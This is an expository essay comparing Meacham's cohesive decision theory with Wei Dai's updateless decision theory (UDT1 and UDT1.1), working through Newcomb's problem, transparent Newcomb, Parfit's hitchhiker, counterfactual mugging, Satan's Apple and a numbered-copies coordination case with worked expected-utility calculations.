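# Cohesive and updateless decision theory compared on Newcomb-like cases

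## Four cases and two ways to value an act

Decision theory studies how an agent ought to choose when she is uncertain what will follow from her choice. Most of it rests on the rule that she should pick the act with the best average result. For most choices, nobody has to be careful about how to take that average, but Newcomb-like problems are an exception. In these, somebody has predicted what the agent will do, or can read it in her face, and her rewards depend on the prediction. The philosopher Christopher Meacham described a rule for such cases, called cohesive decision theory, in *Binding and Its Consequences* (2010). A year earlier, Wei Dai had described a similar rule, updateless decision theory, on the online forum LessWrong. On both theories, the agent judges whole plans instead of single acts. To see why anyone would want such a theory, we first need to look at the ordinary theory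 and the cases that cause trouble for it.

### Credence, utility and updating

An agent's credence in a claim is her degree of confidence in it, a number between 0 and 1, and her credences obey the laws of probability. Her utilities are numbers that measure how much she values each possible outcome. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by her credence in each. Writers on Newcomb-like problems usually count one dollar as one unit of utility, however rich the agent already is.

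Suppose a friend rolls a fair die under a cup and offers the agent a bet. The agent pays $3 now and gets $12 if the die shows a six. Her credence in a six is 1/6, so the bet has an expected utility of 1/6 × 12 − 3 = −1, and she should decline. But before she answers, the friend looks under the cup and tells her, truthfully, that the number is even. She updates by replacing her old credences with credences conditional on what she has learned. Her new credence in a six is her old credence that the number is both six and even, divided by her old credence that it is even, or (1/6) ÷ (1/2) = 1/3. The bet now has an expected utility of 1/3 × 12 − 3 = +1, and she should accept.

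If she had known that the friend would announce "odd" or "even", she could have planned in advance to accept on "even" and decline on "odd". At the outset that plan is worth 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 0 = 0.50, which is better than always accepting (−1) or always declining (0). When she hears the announcement, the planned act is also the one that looks best on her updated credences. Normally, an agent who makes the best plan in advance will act the same way as one who waits, learns and then does what looks best.

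### Evidential and causal expected utility

*Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (Nozick, 1969) presents the best-known case in which the averaging itself is in dispute. The case is named after the physicist William Newcomb, who first formulated it according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*.

**Newcomb's problem.** The agent faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take the opaque box alone or take both. A predictor who is 99% accurate put the million in the opaque box if she expected the agent to take only that box, and otherwise left it empty. The predictor has since gone away.

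Nozick asked only for "enormous confidence" in the predictor. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) uses the figure of 99%, which makes the calculations possible.

What is the expected utility of taking one box? Meacham writes the general formula with a gap in it:

EU(a) = Σ cr(w : a) · u(w)

Here *a* is an act, *w* ranges over the possible worlds (complete ways things might be), *u(w)* is the utility of a world, and *cr(w : a)* is some measure of how probable that world is "if" the agent does *a*. Evidential and causal decision theory define *cr(w : a)* differently.

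Evidential expected utility uses the agent's credence in *w* conditional on *a*, which is the credence she would have if she learned that she was going to do *a*. Taking one box is good evidence that the million is there, so its evidential expected utility is 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000. Taking both is good evidence that the million is not there, so its evidential expected utility is 0.01 × 1,000,000 + 1,000 = 11,000. The evidential agent therefore takes one box, and with these payoffs she would do so whenever the predictor's accuracy was above 50.05%.

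Causal expected utility values an act by what it would bring about. *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (Gibbard and Harper 1978) gave an early exact formulation, in which the agent considers what would happen if she performed each act and weights each outcome by her credence in that conditional. Meacham's formula for causal expected utility uses imaging. Imaging on an act moves the credence of every world where the agent does not perform it to the world, or worlds, that would have been actual if she had. Conditioning, by contrast, removes the worlds where she does not perform the act and scales up her credences in the rest.

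The difference is easy to see with numbers. Say the agent thinks it equally likely that she will take one box or both.

| World | Credence | Conditional on taking one box | Imaged on taking one box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes one box, million there | 0.495 | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| Takes one box, opaque box empty | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| Takes both, million there | 0.005 | 0 | 0 |
| Takes both, opaque box empty | 0.495 | 0 | 0 |

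The predictor has left, so the contents would have been the same if an agent who takes both boxes had taken one instead. Imaging therefore moves the 0.495 in the bottom row to the second row, where the opaque box is also empty. Taking one box then has a causal expected utility of 500,000 and taking both has 501,000, so the causal agent takes both. A different starting credence about her own choice would shift both figures, but the gap would stay at 1,000.

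Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* puts the dispute another way. Both camps can use the same formula, in which the agent lists the possible states of the world, multiplies the credence of each state by the utility of acting in it, and adds the results. They disagree about which lists are legitimate. A causal theorist requires states that the act does not influence, such as "the million is there" and "it is not". An evidential theorist requires states whose probabilities are the same whichever act the agent chooses, such as "the prediction is right" and "the prediction is wrong", which again give 990,000 and 11,000.

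Each side has an argument that the other finds hard to answer. The causal theorist can point out that, whatever the opaque box contains, taking both boxes yields $1,000 more than taking it alone. The evidential theorist can reply that one-boxers tend to end up richer, which Meacham notes both camps accept. David Lewis (1981), in *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, answered for the two-boxers that they never had a choice about the million, because it was not there when they chose; the predictor had reserved the riches for irrational people. Meacham thinks this shows only that causal theory is consistent, which is not much, since an evidential theorist will deny that taking one box was irrational.

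Causal theory looks better in the smoking lesion problem, which Yudkowsky and Soares also discuss. In this problem, a lesion makes people love smoking and also gives them cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. An agent who follows plain evidential theory treats smoking as evidence of the lesion, so she refrains and gives up a pleasure without lowering her risk. Some refined versions of evidential theory have her smoke, but Yudkowsky and Soares remark that those versions also have her take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. From here on, "evidential theory" means the plain version, which has her take one box.

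### A plan the agent will not want to carry out

Now let the agent see the money.

**Transparent Newcomb.** The sums and the predictor are as before, but both boxes are transparent. The predictor puts the million in its box if and only if it expects that the agent, on seeing the million there, would take only that box.

Meacham retells a version of this case from Gibbard and Harper. In his retelling, the predictor predicts whether the agent will take one box or two. Some people must be excluded from the game, because someone disposed to take both boxes when the million is there, and only the empty one when it is not, would falsify any prediction. The wording "on seeing the million" removes this difficulty, because the predictor has to foresee only the agent's response to a full box. Yudkowsky and Soares, who trace their version to Gary Drescher's 2006 work, word it this way, as do MacDermott,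 Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*.

Suppose the agent looks and sees the million. The causal agent takes both boxes, for the same reason as before, and now the evidential agent does too. In Newcomb's problem, the evidential agent's act was evidence about the contents of the opaque box. Here, as MacDermott and colleagues explain, she already knows the contents, so her act gives her no further evidence about them. Given that she has seen the money, taking one box is worth 1,000,000 and taking both is worth 1,001,000.

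A few days earlier, the agent has heard that she will face these boxes, but the predictor has not yet examined her. She compares two plans. On the first, she leaves the $1,000 if she sees the million and takes both boxes if she does not. On the second, she takes both boxes whatever she sees.

- With the first plan, the predictor correctly foresees her restraint 99% of the time and supplies the million. In the remaining 1% the agent finds an empty box and goes home with $1,000. The plan is worth 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 990,010.
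- With the second plan, she finds the million only when the predictor slips up. It is worth 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000.

Evidential and causal agents agree on these figures because, at this early stage, her plan is both evidence about the prediction and a cause of it. Both prefer the first plan by $979,010. But once the million is in front of them, both would rather take the extra $1,000 than stick to that plan.

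The same thing did not happen with the die because what the agent would do on hearing "even" had no effect on how likely she was to hear it. Here, her chance of seeing the million is 99% if she would leave the $1,000 on seeing it and 1% if she would not. Almost all of the expected loss from being someone who takes both boxes comes from the worlds where the box is empty. Once she sees the million and updates, she gives those worlds zero credence, so the loss disappears from her calculation. She has updated correctly, and her desires have not changed.

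She also cannot just resolve in advance to take only one box. If she knows she follows evidential or causal theory, she knows she will take both boxes when the time comes, and a good predictor knows it too. Binding herself before the prediction would help. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that an evidential agent would even pay for a blindfold to avoid seeing what the box contains. This is odd behavior for a rational agent, since the information is free and true.

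The causal agent's preference for the first plan depends on when the prediction is made. Meacham considers a version of the original problem in which the predictor makes her prediction before the agent is born. A causal agent who could bind herself would then have no reason to, since nothing she does can influence the prediction. An evidential agent would still have a reason to bind herself, as long as she has not yet learned what is in the boxes.

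Gibbard and Harper brought up visible boxes to weaken the argument from riches. If the poverty of causal agents in Newcomb's problem counts against causal decision theory, the poverty of evidential agents here should count against evidential decision theory. Gallow's *Riches and Rationality* gives one evidentialist reply through a character called Erica, who found her box empty while another player found a million in his. She argues that they had different evidence and so faced different choices, and that his ending up richer does not make her irrational. This seems a fair defence of what she did at the moment of choice, but it does not address the fact that, before looking, she would have paid a good deal to be someone who acts otherwise.

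Many people find that fact compelling without having a theory about it. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz reports that when he taught Newcomb's problem to undergraduates, few of the one-boxers were evidential theorists. After some discussion, many of the one-boxers agreed that their reasoning, which was about committing to one box, also supported taking one box when both are transparent.

### The hitchhiker and the mugging

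The same conflict arises without boxes. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagines that his car breaks down at midnight in a desert. He promises the only other driver around, a stranger, a great reward for a ride home, payable on arrival. Parfit is "transparent", which here means that he cannot lie convincingly. He also never does what he believes will be worse for himself, so he knows that he would not pay once he was home. The stranger can see this, and Parfit spends the night in the desert. Parfit thinks he could not simply decide to keep his promise: "I cannot decide to do what I know that I shall not do." Later writers made the driver's life depend on the ride, and Yudkowsky and Soares add figures, which Parfit's version lacks.

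**Parfit's hitchhiker.** The agent will die in the desert unless a driver takes her to the city. The rescue is worth $1,000,000 to her. The fare is $1,000, which she can pay only after they arrive, when the driver can't force her to. The driver reads her intentions with 99% accuracy and takes her only if the driver expects to be paid.

Once in the city, the causal agent sees that paying gains her nothing. The evidential agent already knows she is safe, so she too sees paying only as a loss of $1,000. Neither pays, so each is refused the ride 99 times out of 100. Arbital's *Parfit's Hitchhiker*, an entry in an online encyclopedia, points out that this case has the same structure as transparent Newcomb. With these payoffs the match is exact. Arriving in the city corresponds to seeing the million, and paying corresponds to leaving the $1,000 behind. If the Newcomb agent takes both boxes whenever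 the million is missing, every outcome in the hitchhiker case is worth exactly $1,000 less than its counterpart in transparent Newcomb. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that framing explains why some philosophers would nevertheless pay the driver but take both boxes, since death in the desert is vivid and cheating a rescuer feels wrong.

The last case is harder to accept, because the agent who pays gets nothing in return in the actual world. It comes from Vladimir Nesov's (2009) LessWrong post *Counterfactual Mugging*.

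**Counterfactual mugging.** A perfectly honest predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, she asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, she gives the agent $10,000 only if the agent would have paid the $100 on tails. The coin has landed tails, and the predictor explains the setup and asks for the $100.

In Nesov's story, the predictor can work out infallibly what the agent would have done. The agent knew nothing of the arrangement before the toss, so she could not bind herself in advance, and the offer will never be repeated. Nesov also stipulates that the coin lands the same way in nearly all parallel worlds, which rules out an easy answer that appeals to them. After the toss, paying is worth −100 and refusing is worth 0 under both evidential and causal decision theory. LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging* accordingly lists a refusal under both theories. Before the toss, however,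 the expected value is 0.5 × (−100) + 0.5 × 10,000 = 4,950 for an agent who would pay and 0 for one who would not.

In 2007 the philosopher Kenny Easwaran reported a forerunner of this idea from Josh von Korff, then a physics graduate student at Berkeley. A commenter quotes the report under Nesov's post. Von Korff had a story about a traveller in ancient Greece who each day meets either a beggar or a god, and he proposed that one should plan all one's future decisions to maximise expected utility as it stands now, and then stick to them.

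For each case, the table shows what an ordinary agent of either kind chooses. It also shows the values of the plan to give up the smaller sum ($1,000, or $100 in the mugging) and the plan to keep it, both judged before the toss or before anyone has read the agent.

| Case | Evidential agent | Causal agent | Plan to give up the smaller sum | Plan to keep it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | takes one box | takes both | 990,000 | 11,000 |
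| Transparent Newcomb, million in view | takes both | takes both | 990,010 | 11,000 |
| Counterfactual mugging, after tails | refuses | refuses | 4,950 | 0 |
| Parfit's hitchhiker, in the city | refuses | refuses | 989,010 | 10,000 |

People draw different lessons from the last two columns. Parfit would not change the theory of rational action. On the self-interest theory he examines, it can be rational to make oneself trustworthy and still irrational to pay the stranger on arrival, and he sees no contradiction in that. He calls this "rational irrationality" and supports it with the example of a man who takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, so that a robber's threats won't influence him. It is rational for the man to take the drug, even though what he does under its influence is irrational.

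Yudkowsky and Soares reject this split between the disposition and the act. They argue that if it is rational to commit in advance to leaving the $1,000, it is also rational to behave predictably as if one had made that commitment. A defender of Parfit can answer that the disposition and the act are assessed at different times and on different evidence, so one can be rational without the other. Meacham and Dai side against Parfit here, at least in the rules they wrote down. Under both rules, the agent chooses the best plan without considering her latest evidence, and then does her part in it.

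## Cohesive decision theory: do what the best initial plan says

Meacham built his rule to answer an excuse that Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne had offered for the ordinary theory in a 2004 paper on agents who face infinitely many choices. In one of their cases, Satan's Apple, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces (a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on) and offers them to Eve one by one, faster and faster, finishing in two minutes. Each piece is worth its size to her, so the whole apple is worth 1. If she accepts infinitely many pieces, she loses her place in Eden, which is worth 10 to her.

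Eve thinks that her decision about one piece has no bearing on her decisions about the others. If she takes infinitely many others, refusing this one won't save her from expulsion, and if she takes only finitely many, one more won't get her expelled. Either way she gains by taking it. The same reasoning applies to every piece, so she takes them all and ends up with 1 − 10 = −9, whereas refusing them all would have left her with 0. Evidential and causal agents both do this, even though they can foresee the result.

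Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne blame Eve's inability to bind herself. Meacham points out that "binding" could mean either extra willpower or extra options. With extra willpower, the agent would always carry out her plans, but if she followed the ordinary theory, she would plan only what it recommends and do no better than before. So binding has to mean extra options, which let the agent, at each choice, also pick any complete plan and skip straight to its outcome. Eve could then bind herself to a finite number of pieces and stay in Eden. On this view, her expulsion shows how useful binding is and does not count against the ordinary theory.

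Meacham disagrees, because an Eve with extra options faces a different choice from the original Eve. He compares this excuse to one made about an older case. In that case, a man knows that Death has predicted which of two cities he will be in and will meet him there. Whichever city the man settles on, causal theory then favors the other. Some defenders reply that the problem disappears if he can choose at random in a way Death cannot predict, which would also give him a 50% chance of surviving. They may be right, but the man in the story cannot randomize this way. Omniscience would help him too, and nobody excuses a rule's bad results by pointing out that omniscient agents would avoid them.

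A better excuse for the ordinary theory is that if every possible rule led to disaster for agents who cannot bind themselves, it would be unfair to hold the disaster against any one rule. Meacham accepts that reasoning but denies that every rule has this result, and he offers cohesive decision theory as a counterexample. He does not claim that it is the correct theory of rational choice, and he allows that some form of the ordinary theory may still be the most plausible overall.

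### The rule

A decision problem, in Meacham's sense, consists of an agent's current credences, her current utilities and the acts available to her. A comprehensive strategy is a function that assigns to every decision problem, including problems the agent will never meet, one of the acts available in it. A strategy must therefore assign the same act to any two situations in which she has the same credences, utilities and options.

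The cohesive expected utility of a strategy *CS* is:

CoEU(CS) = Σᵢ ic(wᵢ : CS) · iu(wᵢ)

The *wᵢ* are possible worlds, *iu(wᵢ)* is the agent's initial utility for a world, and *ic* is her initial credence function. One can take her initial credences to be either the first she ever had or an ur-prior, the credences she ought to have with no evidence. *CS* is the proposition that she acts in accordance with the strategy. The colon is a placeholder, as in the ordinary formula. Replacing it with conditional credence gives the evidential version of the theory, and replacing it with imaging gives the causal version.

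Under the rule, the agent takes the strategy with the highest cohesive expected utility and performs the act it assigns to her present decision problem. Unlike in the ordinary theory, she evaluates strategies instead of acts, and she does so from her initial standpoint instead of her current one.

A variant of the earlier bet on the die illustrates the rule. The agent can pay $3 to get $12 if the die shows a six, and before she answers, her friend announces "even" or "odd". In this variant, the friend is a perfect judge of character, and before rolling, the friend works out whether the agent would accept the bet on hearing "even". If the agent would decline, the friend gives her $4 whenever the number is odd. We assume that the agent's initial credences date from before the friend assessed her, so the evidential and causal versions agree.

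The agent might face either of two decision problems. Her credence in a six is 1/3 after "even" and 0 after "odd", but her utilities and her options, to accept or decline, are the same in both. If the rest of the strategy stays fixed, there are four possible combinations of choices for the two problems.

Accepting on "even" and declining on "odd" is still worth 0.50, as it was without the gift, because the friend foresees that she would accept on "even" and gives her nothing on an odd number. If she declines on both announcements, she gets nothing on an even number and $4 on an odd one, which is worth 1/2 × 0 + 1/2 × 4 = 2.

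| On "even" | On "odd" | Value without the gift | Value with the gift |
|---|---|---|---|
| accept | accept | −1 | −1 |
| accept | decline | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| decline | accept | −1.50 | 0.50 |
| decline | decline | 0 | 2 |

Suppose the friend announces "even". The best strategy includes declining the bet in this case, so the cohesive agent declines. An ordinary agent accepts, because on her updated credences the bet is worth +1 and she has already missed the gift, which required an odd number. If the case included no gift, the second strategy would be best and the cohesive agent would do what the ordinary agent does.

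The game without the gift also answers the worry that the cohesive agent ignores what she has learned. She accepts on "even" and declines on "odd", and the two problems differ only in her current credences. As Meacham says, current credences play no part in evaluating strategies but are among the inputs to them, so what she hears can change which act the best strategy prescribes without changing which strategy is best.

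Several people complained to Meacham that this is still backwards, and that an agent should do what seems reasonable by her current credences. He replies that if "reasonable" means maximizing ordinary expected utility, the complaint assumes what is in dispute. If it means following cohesive theory, an agent who follows the theory is already doing what is reasonable by her current credences. This is a fair reply to someone who thinks the rule is incoherent, but it gives no positive reason to adopt the initial standpoint. For that, Meacham relies on the rule's verdicts, arguing that one is justified in believing the rule to the extent that it gives the intuitively correct prescriptions.

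### Following a plan one never made

The cohesive agent does not need willpower, foresight or any earlier commitment. If she first hears about the friend's gift after the die has landed, she can still work out which strategy was best and do what it assigns. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes McClennen's "resolute" agent as sticking to a plan that she did well to adopt. In Gauthier's *Assure and Threaten* (1994), an agent keeps a commitment if she expects this to go better than never having made one. Both views start from a commitment the agent actually made, whereas cohesive theory needs only a hypothetical one. Greene's *Success-First Decision Theories* (2018) points out that this difference matters when an agent learns of a prediction only as she is offered the boxes. McClennen may be closer to Meacham than this suggests, since Piper's *McClennen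 on Resolute Choice* discusses a note in which McClennen leaves open the possibility that what an agent *would* have resolved could count as well.

Eve is worse off without a real commitment. She has no best strategy, because taking the first *n* pieces and then stopping is worth 1 − 1/2ⁿ, and one more piece would always be a little better. Where no act is best, Meacham lets an agent settle for any act whose value is within some tiny distance of the upper limit. Suppose the same convention covers strategies, and the distance is a thousandth of a unit. Refusing the ninth piece loses 1/512 of a unit, which is too much, but refusing the tenth loses only 1/1024. So Eve has to take the first nine pieces, and from the tenth on she may take or refuse each one.

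The rule therefore allows Eve to stop but never requires her to. For each later piece, some good-enough strategy has her accept it, so if she keeps switching between such strategies, she could still eat enough pieces to be expelled from Eden. Meacham acknowledges that his rule only permits stopping, while Gauthier's and McClennen's rules oblige her to stop if she committed to stopping beforehand. His counterexample still works, because he needed only a rule that does not *require* the disastrous series of choices.

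Meacham describes an alcoholic who enjoys the atmosphere at her local bar but expects to give in and drink if she goes. Suppose a sober evening there is worth 10 to her, an evening at home 5 and a relapse −50, and she puts the chance of a relapse at 80%. Under the ordinary theory, the expected value of going is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × (−50) = −38, so she should stay at home. Under cohesive theory, the strategy of going and not drinking is worth 10, because its value is calculated on the supposition that she follows it, and a relapse would be a departure from it. She should therefore go to the bar. Meacham lists this among the theory's counterintuitive consequences. The agent needs no willpower to apply the rule, but she has to treat herself as someone who will not relapse when she compares strategies.

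### Why the strategy covers every problem

Choosing a separate plan for each kind of problem would be simpler, but an objection from Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, helps to show what the comprehensive version adds. He places Meacham's rule in a family of theories on which agents choose acts according to whether people disposed to such acts do well, and he doubts that there is any general answer to who does well. In his example, Newcomb's Revenge, the boxes look the same as in Newcomb's problem, but the demon who fills them has tried to detect what the agent would do in *Newcomb's problem*. If she would take one box there, the demon leaves the opaque box empty here. If she would take both there, it puts in the million. Everyone should take both boxes in Newcomb's Revenge, but those who would take one box in the original problem get $1,000, while those who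 would take both get $1,001,000. Schwarz argues that nobody can say which disposition pays better without more information about the world.

A comprehensive strategy covers both problems, and the agent's initial credences supply the missing information, or at least her opinion about it. In the evidential version with infallible predictors, let *p* and *q* be her initial credences in meeting Newcomb's problem and its Revenge. Compared with taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, taking one gains her $999,000 there and loses her $1,000,000 in the Revenge. She should be a one-boxer if 999*p* is greater than 1,000*q*, which is roughly when she initially thought Newcomb's problem more likely than the Revenge.

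This gives Schwarz's question a definite answer for each agent, although agents with different initial credences may get different answers. It also means that, strictly speaking, cohesive theory doesn't determine what to do in a case considered alone. Any calculation for a single case, including the one for the die above, assumes that the agent's behavior in that case is not rewarded or punished in other cases.

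### A version for agents who have changed or forgotten

The first formula depends on two facts about the agent's past, her initial credences and her initial utilities. Two agents could now agree in all their credences, utilities and options, and the rule could still require different acts of them because they had started out differently. Meacham offers a second formula that avoids this:

CoEU₂(CS) = Σᵢ cr(icᵢ) Σⱼ icᵢ(wⱼ : CS) · u(wⱼ)

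Here the *icᵢ* are the credence functions the agent might have started with, and *cr(icᵢ)* is her current credence that she started with *icᵢ*. The inner sum is the strategy's expected utility under one of these functions, calculated with her current utilities *u* instead of her initial ones. The outer sum averages these expected utilities, weighted by *cr(icᵢ)*.

Suppose the agent in the game with the gift cannot remember whether she initially believed the die was fair or loaded, with a 1/2 chance of a six and a 1/10 chance of each other number. If she accepts on "even" and declines on "odd", she gains 9 on a six and loses 3 on a two or a four. Under the "loaded" credences, this strategy is worth 1/2 × 9 + 1/5 × (−3) = 3.90, and declining on both is worth 3/10 × 4 = 1.20. If she is now 80% confident that she began with the "fair" credences, the first strategy is worth 0.8 × 0.50 + 0.2 ×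 3.90 = 1.18 and the second is worth 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 1.20 = 1.84, so she declines on "even". If she thinks the two initial credences equally likely, the strategies are worth 2.20 and 1.60, so she accepts on "even".

The switch to current utilities matters for people whose values change. In a different context, Meacham imagines an agent who at first cares only about the happiness of sentient beings and later cares only about money. Under the first formula, she should keep promoting happiness even after she stops caring about it, whereas under the second she should pursue money.

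Two of Meacham's footnotes suggest why he wanted a rule that depends only on the agent's present state, though he does not spell out his reasons. One concerns the excuse he set out to answer. As it stands, the excuse would also cover absurd rules, such as "maximize expected utility if you can bind yourself, and minimize it if you cannot", since that rule harms only agents who cannot bind themselves. To exclude such rules, he suggests limiting the excuse to rules of "standard form", whose prescriptions depend only on current credences, current utilities and available acts. A defender of the ordinary theory could then dismiss the first formula because it lacks this form, but the second formula has it and so still works as a counterexample.

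The other footnote is about a test that Meacham takes from Brian Skyrms. A decision rule passes if an agent using it to choose among strategies would rank the rule's own strategy among the best. Evidential theory fails in transparent Newcomb, and causal theory fails in Satan's Apple. Meacham says that both of his own rules pass, but he is cautious about the first rule's result because he defined the test only for rules of standard form.

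The second formula weakens the separation between learning and judging plans. Nothing the agent learns can change a strategy's value under the first formula, but under the second, an old diary showing how she used to think about the die could change which strategy is best.

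## Updateless decision theory: choose one policy for every input

Meacham's two formulas differ over how much of her past an agent must be able to recall. Dai began with a computer program that has to produce an output. In *Towards a New Decision Theory* (Dai, 2009), the LessWrong post that introduced updateless decision theory, Dai asks readers to imagine themselves as an AI's decision algorithm. Dai meant the post partly as a stand-in for timeless decision theory, which Eliezer Yudkowsky had discussed on the forum but not yet published.

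### Source code, inputs and world programs

The algorithm has source code *S*. It receives an input *X*, a string of bits containing all its memories and sensory data, and must return an output *Y*. Running *S* to see what it returns doesn't help choose *Y*, because the question is what *S* should be.

Dai treats the physical world as a program that calls *S*. If *S* returns *Y* on input *X*, every program that calls it with *X* receives *Y*. The output also affects programs that never call *S* but contain something logically tied to it, such as a predictor's model of the agent.

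Since the algorithm may not know which program its world is, *S* contains a list of world programs, P₁, P₂ and so on. It also contains a utility function over their execution histories, which are full records of how the programs run. The function takes a whole sequence *E* = ⟨E₁, E₂, …⟩, with one history for each program, and gives a single number. If the agent's preferences about one program do not depend on what happens in another, this number is a weighted sum:

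U(E) = p₁ · u₁(E₁) + p₂ · u₂(E₂) + …

The weights add up to 1 and work like prior probabilities. They belong to the code, and no input changes them.

The algorithm may be unable to work out how a program will run even when it has the program's text, especially if the program includes a complicated predictor. So Dai assumes a "mathematical intuition", a subroutine that assigns probabilities to execution histories given the algorithm's output, and leaves open how to build one.

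McAllister, in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, set out this first version, now known as UDT1, more formally. When the algorithm receives *X*, it calculates a value for each possible output *Y*:

EU_X(Y) = Σ_E M(X, Y, E) · U(E)

*M(X, Y, E)* is the probability, according to the mathematical intuition, that the programs would have the histories *E* if the algorithm returned *Y* on input *X*. For any *X* and *Y*, these probabilities sum to 1. The algorithm returns the output with the highest value. Dai called the use of expected utility a placeholder because nobody had shown that it is the right way to handle uncertainty about mathematics.

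Dai suggested that the list of programs should by default cover every mathematical structure, because we cannot rule out the physicist Max Tegmark's hypothesis that all of them physically exist. The examples below need only a few programs.

### Learning without updating

The formula doesn't revise the weights when an input arrives, but the algorithm's output can still depend on that input, as the game with the die shows. Suppose there are six world programs, one for each face, with a weight of 1/6 each. In the programs for two, four and six, the friend calls *S* with the input "even", and in the other three, the friend calls it with "odd".

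Suppose *S* receives "even" in the version without the gift. Accepting the bet gains 9 in one program and loses 3 in two others, which adds 1/6 × 9 + 2/6 × (−3) = 0.50 to the total. Declining adds 0. The odd programs never call *S* with "even", so they add the same amount either way. An agent who updates would remove the odd programs and double the weights of the rest. She would value the bet at +1 instead of +0.50, but doubling both values doesn't change which is larger. Dai has no explicit updating because the algorithm can ignore any program that its output does not affect, without setting that program's probability to zero and rescaling the others.

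When the gift is added, the $4 in the three odd programs depends on what *S* would return on "even", so the algorithm must now count those programs. It declines the bet, as the cohesive agent does, because the gift is worth more. Dai's example of this kind was counterfactual mugging, written as a short program.

For a longer run of learning, Dai used an urn with five red and five white balls. Somebody draws the balls one at a time without replacement. Before each draw, the algorithm receives the list of colors so far and states a probability that the next ball is red. Its score is the base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to the color drawn, so it scores 0 if it was certain of the right color and −1 if it answered 1/2.

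A Bayesian would divide the number of red balls left by the number of balls left. Dai's claim is that *S* can reach the same answers by looking for whatever maximizes its average score over all the orders in which the balls might come out. Let *q* be its output when the list so far is just "red". Half of all orders start with a red ball, and in 4/9 of those the second ball is red as well. The part of the average score that depends on *q* is:

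1/2 × [4/9 × log₂ q + 5/9 × log₂(1 − q)]

This is highest when *q* = 4/9, which is also the Bayesian's answer. She would have dropped the factor of 1/2 after seeing the first ball, but that factor doesn't change where the maximum is. The same reasoning works for every other list of colors.

In Dai's sample run, the algorithm's first four predictions are 0.5, 0.444, 0.375 and 0.429, and its total score is −7.98. The total would be the same for any color order, because the algorithm's predictions give each of the 252 possible color sequences a probability of 1/252. An algorithm that predicted 1/2 every time would score −10.

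Dai also mentioned a cruder method: *S* generates many random functions from color lists to predictions and keeps the one with the best average. This method compares whole policies, while the UDT1 formula compares outputs for one input at a time. This difference doesn't matter for the urn, because each prediction can be scored separately.

### Two copies who have to choose differently

In 2010, Dai found a case where it does make a difference. *Functional Side Effects*, a later LessWrong post, quotes it.

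**Numbered copies.** A predictor has copied the agent and numbered the copies 1 and 2. Each copy learns its own number and chooses A or B without talking to the other. If they choose different options, each gets $10; otherwise, neither gets anything.

Suppose the agent values both copies' winnings equally, so it is worth 20 in total if the copies choose different options. Copy 1 runs UDT1 on the input "1". Option A is worth 20 times the probability that copy 2 chooses B if copy 1 chooses A, and option B is worth 20 times the probability that copy 2 chooses A if copy 1 chooses B. Copy 2 does the same calculation with the copy numbers swapped. The copies share their code, and being number 1 is no reason to prefer A, so a sensible mathematical intuition would presumably treat the two inputs alike.

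That is enough to leave both copies with 0. If the intuition gives a 100% chance that the copies' choices will match, both options are worth 0 and both copies break the tie the same way. If it gives the other copy a 60% chance of choosing A regardless, each copy values B at 12 and A at 8, so both choose B.

UDT1 would choose correctly if its intuition assigned probability 1 to copy 1 choosing A and copy 2 choosing B, because each copy would then see that it should make that choice. But whoever designed the intuition would already have solved the problem and put the solution into the agent's beliefs.

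Dai's repair, UDT1.1, evaluates policies. In McAllister's notation, *f* is a function that assigns an output to every input, and its value is:

EU(f) = Σ_E M(f, E) · U(E)

*M(f, E)* is now the probability of the histories *E* if the algorithm implements all of *f*. The algorithm finds the policy with the highest value, *f\**, and only then uses its input *X* to look up the output *f\*(X)*. As McAllister notes, the search does not depend on the input, so an algorithm that stores *f\** never has to repeat the search.

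For the numbered copies there are four policies:

| Output on "1" | Output on "2" | Value |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | 0 |
| A | B | 20 |
| B | A | 20 |
| B | B | 0 |

Two policies tie, but the copies break the tie the same way because they run the same code. If they take the policy that comes first alphabetically, copy 1 chooses A, copy 2 chooses B, and both are paid. The same tie-breaker would not help under UDT1, because each copy would apply it to single options and both would choose A.

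The fault can appear even without ties. *Updateless Decision Theory*, the LessWrong wiki's entry on the theory, gives an example. Somebody tosses a coin, shows it to the agent and offers her a choice of $10 or $20. They also simulate what she would have chosen had the coin landed the other way, and if the two choices differ, she gets nothing. She should choose $20 whichever way the coin lands. But suppose a UDT1 agent gives probability *r* to her counterpart's choosing $10, whatever she does herself. Then choosing $10 has an expected value of 10*r* dollars and choosing $20 has an expected value of 20(1 − *r*), so she chooses $10 if *r* is above 2/3. A UDT1.1 agent compares the policies directly and always chooses $20.

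The repair takes a lot of computation if the algorithm checks every policy. There are about a million different 20-bit inputs, so even with only two possible outputs, the number of policies would have more than 300,000 digits.

*Functional Side Effects* raises a different objection. Copy 1 has already seen its number and can determine only its own output, yet UDT1.1 treats it as though it also had complete control over copy 2. That seems fair when the copies want the same thing, but they might want different things. In the comments, the post's author imagines that copy 1 will be terminated if the letters match and copy 2 if they differ. The author would choose at random so that the other copy could not take advantage. UDT1.1 gives no guidance here if the utility function counts the copies equally, since one of them is terminated whatever they do.

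A commenter replied that the agent chooses the policy before processing the number, so both copies choose the same policy and the question of who controls whom is largely a matter of wording. The commenter also said that if seeing the number would change what the agent wants, she has even more reason to settle the policy first. The two eventually agreed that "input" should mean only the information the agent has not yet processed, and that everything else she knows counts as part of her code.

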